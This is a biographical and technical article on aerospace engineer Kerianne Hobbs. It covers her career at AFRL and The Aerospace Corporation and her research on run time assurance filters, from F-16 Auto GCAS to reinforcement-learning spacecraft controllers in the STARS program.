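# Kerianne Hobbs: career and research on safe autonomy for aircraft and spacecraft

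## Education and career

Kerianne Hobbs is an American aerospace engineer who works on the safety of autonomous aircraft and spacecraft, especially those controlled by neural networks. Her best-known research is on run time assurance (RTA), in which a component monitors a system in operation and replaces or modifies commands that would break a safety constraint. Hobbs leads space vehicle autonomy and trust research at The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit company that advises the US government on space systems. Many papers and web pages still list her earlier post at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), where she founded and led the safe autonomy team.

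*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), by Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, lists Hobbs's current title in its biography. Much of the work of her new employer, The Aerospace Corporation, is evaluating technology that others build. The corporation (2025) describes itself as an independent adviser to government and gives the example of Pit Boss, the autonomous subsystem for a constellation of satellites in low Earth orbit. When DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, was choosing among proposals for Pit Boss, the corporation assessed which concepts were most likely to succeed.

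### Why autonomous controllers are hard to certify

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its written requirements, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. Certification is an authority's formal decision, based on evidence from both kinds of check, that the system is fit to operate. For a simple controller, analysis and a manageable number of tests can supply that evidence.

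Hobbs's dissertation abstract, in Georgia Tech's *Phd Defense by Kerianne Hobbs* (2020), explains why this does not work for more advanced controllers. Tests and simulations cover only part of the state space, the set of all conditions the system could be in. Engineers cannot simply interpolate between the tested points if the state space is large, the dynamics are nonlinear, the system learns or wears out, or its surroundings are uncertain or hostile. As a rough illustration, it takes twelve numbers to describe a rigid spacecraft's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, so testing every combination of just ten values for each number would take a trillion runs.

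Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error in simulation, adds to the difficulty. The training algorithm uses a numerical reward to measure how good the controller's behaviour was, and training takes thousands to millions of simulations. The result is a neural network control system that turns observations of the vehicle's state into commands. Such networks are usually small, with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each. Nobody can tell by inspecting a network what it will do in a situation that training left out. This is a bigger worry than randomness, because the networks typically give the same output every time for the same observation. Hobbs and colleagues judge that mathematical proofs about such networks still work only for small state spaces and short time horizons. They also describe a "trust gap", in which operators will not trust a system without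 extensive testing but will not test it extensively in space until they trust it.

Run time assurance (RTA) avoids part of the difficulty of proving a control system safe. Engineers leave the primary controller (a human, a conventional program or a neural network) unproven and concentrate on the component that checks its commands. Hobbs has spent most of her career making this approach work, first for aircraft and then for spacecraft.

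### Degrees

Hobbs earned a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, a master's in astronautical engineering from the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT), and a doctorate in aerospace engineering from the Georgia Institute of Technology. AFIT is the Air Force's graduate school and is located at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, where the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) also has its headquarters.

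The biographies in Hobbs's papers list these degrees without years. The master's probably dates from 2016, when Kerianne H. Gross wrote a thesis titled *Evaluation of Verification Approaches Applied to a Nonlinear Control System*, which is in AFIT's *CSRA Theses and Dissertations*. This is probably Hobbs's thesis under an earlier surname, an inference based on the matching first name, school and subject.

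Georgia Tech scheduled Hobbs's doctoral defence for 13 March 2020, and her later papers also date the finished dissertation to 2020. *Elicitation and Formal Specification of Run Time Assurance Requirements for Aerospace Collision Avoidance Systems* applies lessons from a fighter aircraft's safety system to spacecraft. Eric Feron and Glenn Lightsey were joint advisors. The other committee members included Moriba Jah, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, and Alwyn Goodloe of NASA's Safety Critical Avionics Systems Branch.

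### The Air Force Research Laboratory

By then Hobbs had been working on programs at AFRL, the main research and development centre for the Air Force and Space Force, for about nine years. Castrejon's profile for the laboratory's public affairs office, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, dates Hobbs's autonomy work there from 2011. The early programs covered automated air refuelling and two collision avoidance systems. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, and Auto ACAS is its counterpart for collisions between aircraft. Hobbs helped develop and test this technology for the F-16.

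From 2015 to 2019, Hobbs worked in AFRL's autonomous controls branch, where she saw how engineers verify and validate very complex systems. That experience shaped her later work. "To me, an AI-based autonomous system was pretty much the ultimate challenge," Hobbs told Castrejon. In 2020, the year she earned her doctorate, she started a team to find ways to assure the safety of AI-based autonomy in air and space vehicles.

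The team belonged to ACT3, AFRL's Autonomy Capability Team, where Hobbs was safe autonomy and space lead within the laboratory's Sensors Directorate. Jared Culbertson, a mathematician who joined the directorate in 2010, helped found ACT3 and works on reinforcement learning. ACT3 includes government researchers and staff from contractors and university institutes. The University of Dayton Research Institute has a space autonomy team whose main job is to support ACT3.

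Hobbs told Castrejon that engineers at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) can move into program management, work across many engineering programs or specialize in one subject, and she credited the laboratory with helping her become a specialist. AFRL specialists answer technical questions from the Air Force and the Pentagon, and they monitor immature technology in industry to see when it is ready to use. Hobbs's post also came to involve a good deal of management. In late 2023, AFRL reported that Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS), a three-year program she directed, had a project team of 50 researchers across 10 sites.

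Hobbs also mentored students as part of her job. John Schierman, an AFRL colleague, told Castrejon that she had worked with several women in graduate school and helped find funding for their summer internships at the laboratory. He said some of her former students had stayed in the field and kept working with her team.

Hobbs appears to have done all of this work as a civilian. AFRL's profile and the biographies in Hobbs's papers use the title "Dr." and mention no military rank or service. The AFIT degree is consistent with this, because the school teaches civilians as well as officers.

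### The move to The Aerospace Corporation

Judging by the affiliations on her papers, Hobbs moved from AFRL to The Aerospace Corporation between January 2025 and October 2026. In January 2025, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) still listed her at AFRL, with an Air Force email address and the ACT3 title. The October 2026 paper lists her at The Aerospace Corporation's site in Chantilly, Virginia. She was probably working with the corporation's staff some time before October, since that paper cites an earlier 2026 paper she wrote with Gabriel Behrendt and Alexandra Mangel, both now engineers there.

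Hobbs continued to work on the same subject after changing employers. The October 2026 paper covers a neural network controller that grew out of the AFRL research and was later tested in orbit. Eighteen of its 22 authors work at the corporation, and the other four come from AFRL, the University of Dayton Research Institute and Texas A&M University. Mathew Bissonnette, its second author, manages the corporation's laboratory for collaborative and autonomous vehicles and earlier led flight controls analysis for the Atlas V and Falcon 9 rockets.

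By October 2026, Kyle Dunlap had succeeded Hobbs as ACT3's safe autonomy and space lead. He was the team's run time assurance lead at the time of the January 2025 paper.

### Collaborators

Several of Hobbs's longest collaborations go back to Georgia Tech. Feron, her doctoral advisor, later published with her on safety requirements for spacecraft that manoeuvre automatically. She met Mark Mote, a fellow graduate student, in a laboratory that studied safety for robots and autonomous vehicles. Both wanted to apply the work to aerospace, so they began to collaborate on RTA. Mote later co-founded Pytheia, an AI startup. Hobbs and Mote wrote a long tutorial, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022), with Feron, Matthew Abate and Samuel Coogan, a control theorist at Georgia Tech. *IEEE Control Systems Magazine* published it in 2023. Coogan and Hobbs published together again in 2024,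 on keeping a system safe despite outside disturbances.

Schierman knew RTA before Hobbs did. He spent about 20 years as a contractor, mostly working on this subject, and met Hobbs during that time. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* lists his employer as Barron Associates, a small company that develops advanced control systems. He later joined AFRL's Aerospace Systems Directorate, and he and Hobbs continued to collaborate after she moved to the Sensors Directorate.

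Dunlap and Nathaniel Hamilton, who belong to a younger group, have both published repeatedly with Hobbs on reinforcement learning and RTA. Dunlap began publishing with her in 2021 while at the University of Cincinnati, and completed a master's thesis on RTA there in 2022. Hamilton has a doctorate in electrical engineering from Vanderbilt University and studies how to build safety into the learning process itself. He has supported the AFRL team from outside the government, first at the nonprofit Parallax Advanced Research and then at the University of Dayton Research Institute, where he leads the space autonomy team. Dunlap and Hamilton also co-wrote the October 2026 paper, so the group has continued since Hobbs left the laboratory.

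Hobbs formed other partnerships because a safe controller also needs people who can supervise it and a place to test it. Joseph Lyons, a psychologist who began working for the Air Force in 2005, is AFRL's senior scientist for human-machine teaming and studies when people trust automation. Sean Phillips works on the control of groups of satellites at AFRL's site in Albuquerque, New Mexico, where he runs a laboratory that uses drones in place of spacecraft. By 2021, he and Hobbs had co-authored work on a test problem for satellites that operate close to one another. Phillips and Lyons both worked with her on STARS.

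Hobbs's link to her present employer, The Aerospace Corporation, also dates from this period. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to rate how mature and how trusted an autonomous space system is, with contributors from AFRL, NASA, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the research organisation MITRE. Another co-author was Ben Bycroft of The Aerospace Corporation, who now directs vehicle autonomy and system trust there. Hobbs had therefore been working with him for at least two years before her move.

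### Honours

Hobbs's best-known award is the 2018 Collier Trophy, shared with the rest of the team behind Auto GCAS. The trophy is an annual American prize for achievement in aeronautics or astronautics. Being a member of the team does not mean that Hobbs invented the system or led its development.

Hobbs's later honours were individual. In 2020 AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and electronics, named her to its 40 Under 40 list, which recognises early-career contributions to science and technology. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), the main professional society in the field, then made her an Associate Fellow in its 2024 class. It announced the class on 3 October 2023, so some sources give 2023 as the year of the honour. In reporting it, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) called Hobbs a nationally recognised expert and singled out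 run time assurance. Hobbs said that associate fellowship recognises contributions that reach beyond AFRL to aerospace as a whole.

In 2026 Hobbs was in the first class of AIAA's 30/30 program. AIAA launched the program that May to recognise 30 people in their thirties for technical achievement, innovation and leadership (AIAA, 2026). Candidates could nominate themselves, and AIAA members with expertise in each field reviewed the nominations.

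## Run time assurance, from aircraft collision avoidance to a general method

Auto GCAS, the system whose team won the Collier Trophy, is the example behind much of Hobbs's thinking about run time assurance (RTA). The 2023 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues opens with an emergency from May 2016. An F-16 student pilot passed out over the Arizona desert in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, according to the *Auto GCAS* page of Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with AFRL and NASA.

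The Air Force had begun fitting the system in late 2014, and Air Combat Command counted this as its fourth save. The latest total is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved, according to Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. He is cited in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language report from 2 December on plans to fit the system to Israeli F-16s. AFRL gave the same figures in 2023, so either no saves have been confirmed since then or nobody has updated the public count.

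### How Auto GCAS works

Auto GCAS uses GPS, a digital terrain map and data on the aircraft's performance to predict the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery started now. It starts the recovery when that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain. A dive alone doesn't trigger it, because fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull, and it returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

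The designers needed to know how late an automatic recovery had to start so that pilots would not find it a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they were no longer comfortable. The designers measured the "time available", which is zero for a recovery that would just scrape the ground. They used the pilots' choices to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time available than that is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

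Preventing collisions ranks only third among Auto GCAS's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order of priorities was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots switch it off. Flight testing ended in 2010 with 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights and no failures, according to Air Combat Command.

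Hobbs co-wrote two 2012 papers on older aircraft, both listed in the tutorial's references. One covers a design for F-16s built before the Block 40 version, and the other covers F-16s with analogue flight controls. The US Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week. In its budget request for 2026, the Navy said that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over the past two decades, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

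### The dissertation: from aircraft to spacecraft

In her 2020 dissertation, Hobbs observed that engineers usually design RTA systems ad hoc for each application, although the systems have a lot in common. According to the abstract published by Georgia Tech, she studied Auto GCAS to find the design elements and requirements that any last-instant collision avoidance system would share, in air or in space. She then applied them to a conceptual spacecraft that flies close to other objects without human control.

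The basic RTA design has a monitor, a backup controller and a switch between the primary and backup controllers. Hobbs extended it to cover human interaction, system faults and safety interlocks, which are conditions that forbid a manoeuvre. The "do no harm" and "do not interfere" lists for Auto GCAS are made up of these concerns. For example, an interlock can forbid a sudden manoeuvre while a vehicle is attached to another one, because it could damage both.

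For this extended design Hobbs wrote templates for formal requirements, meaning requirements in a mathematical language with only one possible reading. The requirements themselves came from four places: the elements shared with Auto GCAS, published constraints on spacecraft guidance, a structured assessment of hazards, and the act of formalization, which tends to expose gaps. To illustrate with a made-up pair of rules:

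- Always: if the monitor predicts a collision, start the manoeuvre.
- Always: if a supporting sensor has failed, do not start the manoeuvre.

Both rules sound sensible in English, but writing them formally shows that they contradict each other whenever a sensor fails just before a predicted collision, so the engineer has to decide which one takes priority.

Hobbs checked the requirements using model checking and compositional reasoning. Model checking automatically searches a model's possible behaviours for any that break a rule. Compositional reasoning divides the system into parts and proves something about each part, given assumptions about its inputs. For instance, if the navigation unit has a guaranteed accuracy, the proof for the monitor can rely on that accuracy to show that warnings are timely, and the proof for the backup controller can rely on timely warnings to show that separation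 is maintained. Both methods can show that a set of requirements is consistent and sufficient for a model of the system, but not that flight software meets those requirements.

### Constraint sets and safe sets

The dissertation dealt mostly with switching to a backup controller, while the tutorial covers a wider range of designs and gives them a common mathematical description. At each moment the vehicle has a state x, such as its position and velocity. The primary controller produces a desired command, u_des. The RTA takes x and u_des and produces the actual command, u_act, which should keep the vehicle safe and otherwise stay as close to u_des as possible.

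Engineers write each safety rule as a function φ that must not be negative. If two aircraft must stay 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment:

C_A = {x : φ_i(x) ≥ 0 for every rule i}

Being in this set is not enough. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. The safe set C_S is the part of C_A from which the vehicle can stay within the rules from now on. Under a suitable control law it has a property called forward invariance:

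if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀

The size of the safe set depends on the controller and on the limits of the vehicle's engines, brakes or thrusters. A car with good brakes has a larger safe set than one with poor brakes.

There are two ways to tell whether a state is safe. In explicit monitoring, engineers work out the boundary of the safe set in advance as a function h, with h(x) ≥ 0 inside the set. Checking a state during operation takes very little computation, but finding h becomes intractable for complicated systems with many state variables, and the methods that scale often give a safe set much smaller than the true one.

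Implicit monitoring avoids the search for a large h by simulating the backup controller from the current state for a limited time T. The state counts as safe if the simulated path stays in the constraint set and ends in a small backup set where the vehicle can remain indefinitely. The backup set could be standing still for a car, circling for a fixed-wing aircraft, or, for a spacecraft, coasting on an orbit that stays clear of its neighbour. Auto GCAS uses implicit monitoring. The method's weakness is that it needs an accurate prediction, and errors tend to grow with the length of the simulated path.

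### Switching and optimization filters

An RTA also needs a way to intervene. A switching filter, also called a simplex architecture, predicts the next state under the desired command. If that state is safe, the command passes through unchanged. If it is unsafe, the filter substitutes the backup controller's command, u_b:

u_act = u_des if the next state is in C_S, and u_b otherwise

The logic is simple enough to check thoroughly, but the interventions are abrupt. A filter that returns control as soon as the danger passes may also switch repeatedly between controllers, which wears out actuators. A latched design prevents this by keeping the backup in control until a set condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

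An optimization filter makes a smaller correction. The main kind, the active set invariance filter, applies to systems in which the command enters the equations of motion linearly:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

At each instant the filter solves a small optimization problem:

choose u to minimize ‖u − u_des‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set, h is large, so the condition lets h fall quickly. Near the boundary, h must fall more slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If an allowed command always exists, h is called a control barrier function. Since dh/dt is linear in u, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably.

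### An illustration: a vehicle approaching a wall

The tutorial uses a vehicle that moves in a straight line towards a wall at position 0. Its position p is negative until it reaches the wall, its speed towards the wall is v, and its acceleration u must lie between −1 and 1. The starting numbers below are illustrative and don't come from the tutorial.

Under full braking the vehicle needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, and the distance it has is −p. While the vehicle is approaching, this gives

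h = −2p − v²

At p = −8 and v = 3, h is 16 − 9 = 7, so the state is safe. At the same position with v = 5, h is 16 − 25 = −9. The vehicle has not hit the wall yet, but it needs 12.5 units to stop and has only 8, so a collision is inevitable.

Suppose the speed is 3 and the primary controller commands full acceleration, u = +1. A switching filter that looks 0.5 seconds ahead predicts p = −6.375 and v = 3.5, which gives h = 0.5. That is still safe, so the filter passes the command through. At the next step, another half second of acceleration would lower h to −7, so the filter switches to full braking. If the braking continues, the vehicle stops 0.25 units from the wall.

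An optimization filter with α(h) = h intervenes earlier and more gently. For this vehicle dh/dt = −2v(1 + u), so the condition at the starting point is

−6(1 + u) + 7 ≥ 0, or u ≤ 1/6

The allowed command closest to +1 is therefore 1/6, and the filter applies it immediately. As h shrinks, the limit on u moves steadily towards full braking. The limit depends strongly on the choice of α. With α(h) = 2h, it would be 4/3 at the starting point, so the filter would initially let the full command through.

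Hobbs and colleagues simulated the same kind of vehicle with explicit and implicit versions of both filters, updating the command ten times a second. The explicit and implicit switching filters behaved almost identically, as did the two optimization filters, which were slightly more cautious because of α. In this simple case, the choice between explicit and implicit monitoring therefore depends mostly on which is easier to build.

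### How far the guarantee goes

Hobbs and colleagues claim that a properly verified RTA keeps the system safe for all time, whatever the primary controller does. Mote told Castrejon, more informally, that engineers can wrap any potentially unsafe system and "know nothing about what's actually at the core". The claim is mathematically correct. In the wall example, the calculation does not depend on how the primary controller chose +1, so the controller could be a pilot, a neural network or a random number generator. Engineers can also upgrade the primary controller without a new safety proof.

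The proof is about a model, however, and the authors write that real systems rarely, if ever, follow their models precisely. Suppose that the vehicle's brakes deliver only 80% of what the filter assumes. After the half second of acceleration that the switching filter allowed, the vehicle needs about 7.7 units to stop but has only 6.375, so it hits the wall even though the filter worked as designed. To account for such errors, the authors add a disturbance w with known bounds to the model and require the filter to satisfy its safety condition for every value of w within those bounds. For the weak brakes this would mean using h = −1.6p − v², which would have blocked the acceleration from the start. This approach makes the safe set smaller and interventions more frequent, and the guarantee still fails if the real disturbance exceeds the bounds.

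A filter also needs accurate data about the state it is checking. If a navigation unit fails, Auto GCAS could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors its own hardware and data, and does not activate if it finds a fault. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection until the fault clears.

Avoiding other aircraft is harder, because a terrain map does not show where they are. Auto ICAS, which combines ground and midair collision avoidance, did well in flight tests in 2017. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, written before mid-2022, the Air Force still could not field it because the aircraft lacked a suitable encrypted data link for sharing their position, speed and altitude.

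The third condition is that someone can write the safety rules down. This is easy enough for a minimum distance or a maximum speed, but much harder for a rule such as "do no harm", which the Auto GCAS designers had to turn into a long list of specific conditions. Hobbs and colleagues concede that engineers can rarely capture all the constraints in one mathematical expression, because the right action also depends on subsystems, faults and people. They quote the view that specification is "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems. A filter enforces only the rules it has, so a primary controller can still do damage that no rule describes.

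The RTA itself must also be checked, but a second RTA to watch the first would need a third, and so on. The tutorial argues that the RTA is separate from the primary controller and usually simpler, so engineers can verify it with the formal methods of Hobbs's dissertation. This argument is most convincing for a switching filter with one pre-planned manoeuvre. An optimization filter is harder to check because engineers must show that an allowed command always exists, and the tutorial recommends keeping a backup controller for cases where the solver finds none. The first ASTM standard for RTA on unmanned aircraft used the switching design, and its second version allowed other filters.

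The sidebar "To RTA or not to RTA?" explains when engineers should leave RTA out. RTA adds cost and complexity, more parts that can fail, and more ways for an attacker to get in. It can also increase the evidence that certification requires. Engineers should not use it if a simple controller would do the job, or if they can test or verify the primary controller thoroughly. It may also be unnecessary in a system that is not critical to safety or to the mission. This advice is consistent with the tutorial's description of RTA as a "near-term certification path", because RTA may be the only practical route for a controller that could not be certified without it. Even then, according to the tutorial, engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

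### Several rules at once, and disturbances

Most real vehicles must follow more than one rule, and Hobbs told Castrejon that combining different safety systems was one of the biggest challenges in the field. At the time, two aircraft at the Air Force's Test Pilot School, a Learjet and the X-62A VISTA, already had a form of RTA that confined experimental autonomy to a reduced range of speeds and other flight conditions. If the aircraft left that range, a human pilot took over. Hobbs wanted to add geofencing, which keeps an aircraft inside a set geographic area.

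A manoeuvre that satisfies one rule can break another. For example, an aircraft that climbs to avoid the ground might cross a geofence. The tutorial compares two ways of handling such conflicts. Designers can keep the safety systems separate and respond to the most critical threat first, as a human pilot would. This makes each system easier to verify and replace, but the aircraft may sometimes cross the geofence. Alternatively, an integrated system such as Auto ICAS can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies every rule, but it costs much more and takes much longer to develop.

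Optimization filters are another way to combine rules, because each rule becomes one more condition in the same calculation. Molnar, Hobbs and colleagues took this approach in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024). Their filter changes the flight controller's commands only when necessary to keep an aircraft away from other traffic and inside a three-dimensional boundary. Finding suitable barrier functions is harder here than in the example of the vehicle and the wall, because an aircraft cannot brake to a halt and its commands affect its position only indirectly. If h is just the distance to the boundary, dh/dt depends on the current velocity but not on the command, so the filter cannot control it by changing the command. The barrier function therefore has to account for the aircraft's motion as well as its position. The filter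 handled collision avoidance and geofencing together in simulation, including on a detailed model of the aircraft's dynamics.

Hobbs, Coogan and others have also addressed disturbances in 2024 and 2025 papers on robust backup barrier functions. These functions apply to optimization filters with implicit monitoring, which rely on a simulated backup path. Wind or an unmodelled force would push the real vehicle off that path, so the 2024 method surrounds the path with a tube covering everywhere a disturbance of limited size could take the vehicle. The filter requires the whole tube to stay within the rules. Because the tube widens over time, a longer prediction eventually makes the filter more cautious.

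## Reinforcement learning under run time assurance at AFRL

A filter can keep a spacecraft safe, but only the primary controller can complete the mission. Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS), the three-year program that Hobbs directed at AFRL, worked on both together. In their January 2025 paper on the program, Hobbs and colleagues list four objectives:

- Train neural networks by reinforcement learning to control several satellites and make decisions for them.
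- Develop RTA that prevents hazards while keeping the satellites on their mission.
- Design interfaces that let people direct the autonomy.
- Build a laboratory for testing cooperating satellites, and use it to evaluate the networks, the RTA and the interfaces.

AFRL paid for STARS, which had 50 researchers in late 2023, through its Seedlings for Disruptive Capabilities Program, but the paper gives no budget.

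In the hypothetical mission, one or more satellites would fly close to another object and inspect it, as they might before a repair. Flying this close is risky. In 2005 the DART spacecraft, which was supposed to meet another satellite without human help, collided with it after a series of faults. Orbital Express succeeded in 2007 with autonomous capture, refuelling and inspection. STARS differed from earlier programs in its plan to let a neural network control the vehicle's motion.

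### The docking and inspection tasks

Both of the program's main tasks involve a "chief", a passive spacecraft in a circular orbit, and a "deputy" that the network controls. The simulator computes the deputy's motion relative to the chief using the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation for spacecraft that are close together.

The team began with a docking challenge problem, published in 2021, about a spacecraft that could thrust in only one direction and turn with a single reaction wheel, a spinning wheel inside the vehicle. In 2022 it released the safe reinforcement learning benchmarks, which covered docking in two and three dimensions and the spacecraft from the challenge problem. Each benchmark included equations of motion, performance measures, a speed limit and initial training results. The team used a standard interface, OpenAI Gym, so that other researchers could try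 their own algorithms on the same tasks.

Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, describe later versions of both tasks. In docking, the deputy starts 100 to 150 metres from the chief and has 2,000 seconds to come within 10 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. On the way it should obey a speed limit that tightens as the distance d shrinks:

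v_max = 0.2 + 0.00205 × (d − 10)

At 100 metres the limit is about 0.38 metres per second.

In the inspection task, the chief is a sphere with 99 points on its surface. The deputy inspects a point by viewing it while the Sun shines on it. Since the Sun appears to circle the chief, some points stay dark for a long time, and the deputy has up to 3.4 hours to finish. The reward is 0.1 for each new point and −1 for a collision, minus a penalty for fuel use. The fuel penalty starts very low. It rises while the networks in training inspect more than 90% of the points on average and falls if they drop below 80%, so they learn to inspect first and save fuel later.

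Later versions of the inspection task let the network control rotation as well as thrust, and added more deputies. Other STARS studies had satellites inspect a tumbling object.

### One control cycle

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, give the details of one inspection network and its filter. A control cycle has four steps:

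1. The network receives 11 numbers: three for position, three for velocity, the Sun's angle, the number of points inspected so far, and three for the direction of the nearest cluster of uninspected points.
2. Two hidden layers of 256 nodes each turn these numbers into a desired thrust along three axes, up to 1 newton on each. This version assumes that the 12-kilogram deputy always faces the chief. Networks that also control rotation propose a turn as well.
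3. The RTA compares the command with the safety constraints, and either passes it unchanged or finds the closest command that satisfies them.
4. The deputy moves, and the simulator updates its position and the list of inspected points.

Suppose the deputy is 100 metres away and approaching at 0.35 metres per second when the network commands full thrust towards the chief. One second of that thrust would raise the speed to about 0.43 metres per second, above the docking task's limit. An optimization filter with α(h) = h, as in the wall example, would cut the thrust from 1 newton to about 0.4.

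### The safety constraints

Hobbs and colleagues write of 14 constraints but list 11 kinds. Some kinds need more than one function, which may account for part of the difference. For example, a velocity limit on each axis takes three. Six kinds concern the deputy's path:

- It must not hit the chief or another deputy.
- It must slow down as it approaches the chief.
- It must not wander too far away.
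- It must stay under a maximum velocity on each axis.
- If it loses its thrusters, it must be on a path that will not drift into the chief.
- It must not use more than a set amount of fuel.

The other five kinds of constraint limit rotation speed, keep sensitive sensors away from the Sun, keep the antenna in contact with the ground, maintain battery charge, and prevent parts from getting too hot or cold. The optimization filter enforces most of the constraints together. The team could not write the fuel limit as a control barrier function, so a switching filter enforces it.

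Some constraints overlap on purpose. The collision constraint permits any approach speed from which the deputy could still brake in time. For a 12-kilogram deputy with 1 newton of thrust and 50 metres in which to brake, that is up to roughly 2.9 metres per second. The docking speed limit at the same distance is about 0.3 metres per second, which leaves time to deal with a fault.

In *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024), McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues worked out the constraints on pointing for a small satellite. Its sensor had to point at least 40 degrees away from the Sun, one side had to stay below 10 °C, and the battery had to hold at least 1 kilojoule. These rules can conflict, for instance when the solar panel needs sunlight but turning it towards the Sun would expose the sensor. The team therefore let the filter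 break the communication rule when it could find no other solution, since satellites only need to contact the ground at certain times.

They ran 5,000 simulations from random starting states that satisfied every rule, and 98.32% broke no rules, not counting the communication rule. The other 84 runs are concerning because the simulation had no disturbances or measurement errors. About half of them broke the sensor rule. Failures were more common when the reaction wheels started close to their maximum speed, which suggests that the satellite sometimes had too little turning ability left to satisfy all the rules. Such a run would have started outside the safe set. The study did not use a neural network.

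### Training with the filter on

Engineers can run the RTA during training as well as in operation. This prevents crashes while the network is learning, but the network may never learn to be safe by itself. If the network commands full thrust towards the chief and the RTA brakes instead, the training algorithm credits the good result to the full-thrust command.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested how serious this is in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each part does. The team had tried to replicate published results in safe reinforcement learning and found that almost all the claimed improvements disappeared under fair comparison. Some papers, for example, had given their own method easier starting conditions.

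They trained 880 networks, or "agents", in five configurations:

- no RTA and no safety penalty
- no RTA, with a penalty for breaking a safety rule
- RTA with no penalty
- RTA with a penalty each time it intervened
- RTA with "corrected actions", where the training data recorded the filter's command in place of the network's

The tasks were balancing a pendulum, docking in two dimensions and docking in three. The filters were switching and optimization designs, each with explicit and implicit monitoring. The researchers trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from the actions of the current network, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which puts more weight on exploring new actions. They repeated each combination with 10 random seeds, then tested every trained agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

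Agents depended on the filter most clearly in two-dimensional docking with PPO and an implicit switching filter. Those trained without a penalty for interventions docked successfully 92% of the time with the filter on and 34% with it off. Training with the penalty narrowed the gap, to 73% with the filter on and 46% with it off. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about as well with the filter on as with it off, at 89% and 92%.

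With an explicit switching filter, the success rates in two-dimensional docking look much more reassuring. The last column gives the average share of time steps in which the agent broke a speed rule with the filter off.

| Training configuration | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Steps breaking a speed rule, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RTA, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 51% |
| No RTA, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | under 1% |
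| RTA, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| RTA, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | under 1% |
| RTA, corrected actions | 0% | 0% | nearly 100% |

Agents trained with RTA and no penalty docked almost as often without the filter as with it, but without it they exceeded the speed limit two-thirds of the time, which a test of docking success alone would have missed. Their reward did not account for the speed limit, and the filter had enforced it during training.

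Training on corrected actions worked badly even on the simple pendulum task. PPO agents trained this way kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the filter on, but for only 65 on average without it.

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that training with RTA always carries a risk of dependence, although whether a particular agent becomes dependent is partly determined by the random seed. The most consistent configuration overall used penalties and no RTA. If training itself must be safe, for example on real hardware, they recommend RTA with a penalty. With PPO, that configuration often did better than penalties alone. The comparison between PPO and SAC is less convincing because the docking rewards were chosen with PPO in mind. In two-dimensional docking with the explicit switching filter, SAC agents succeeded less than 6% of the time in every configuration.

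A network trained behind a filter may not be safe once the filter is removed, so engineers need to penalize interventions during training, then test the network alone and count violations as well as successes. This also matters when the filter is meant to stay on, because if it fails, the system still has a working layer of protection only if the network is safe by itself.

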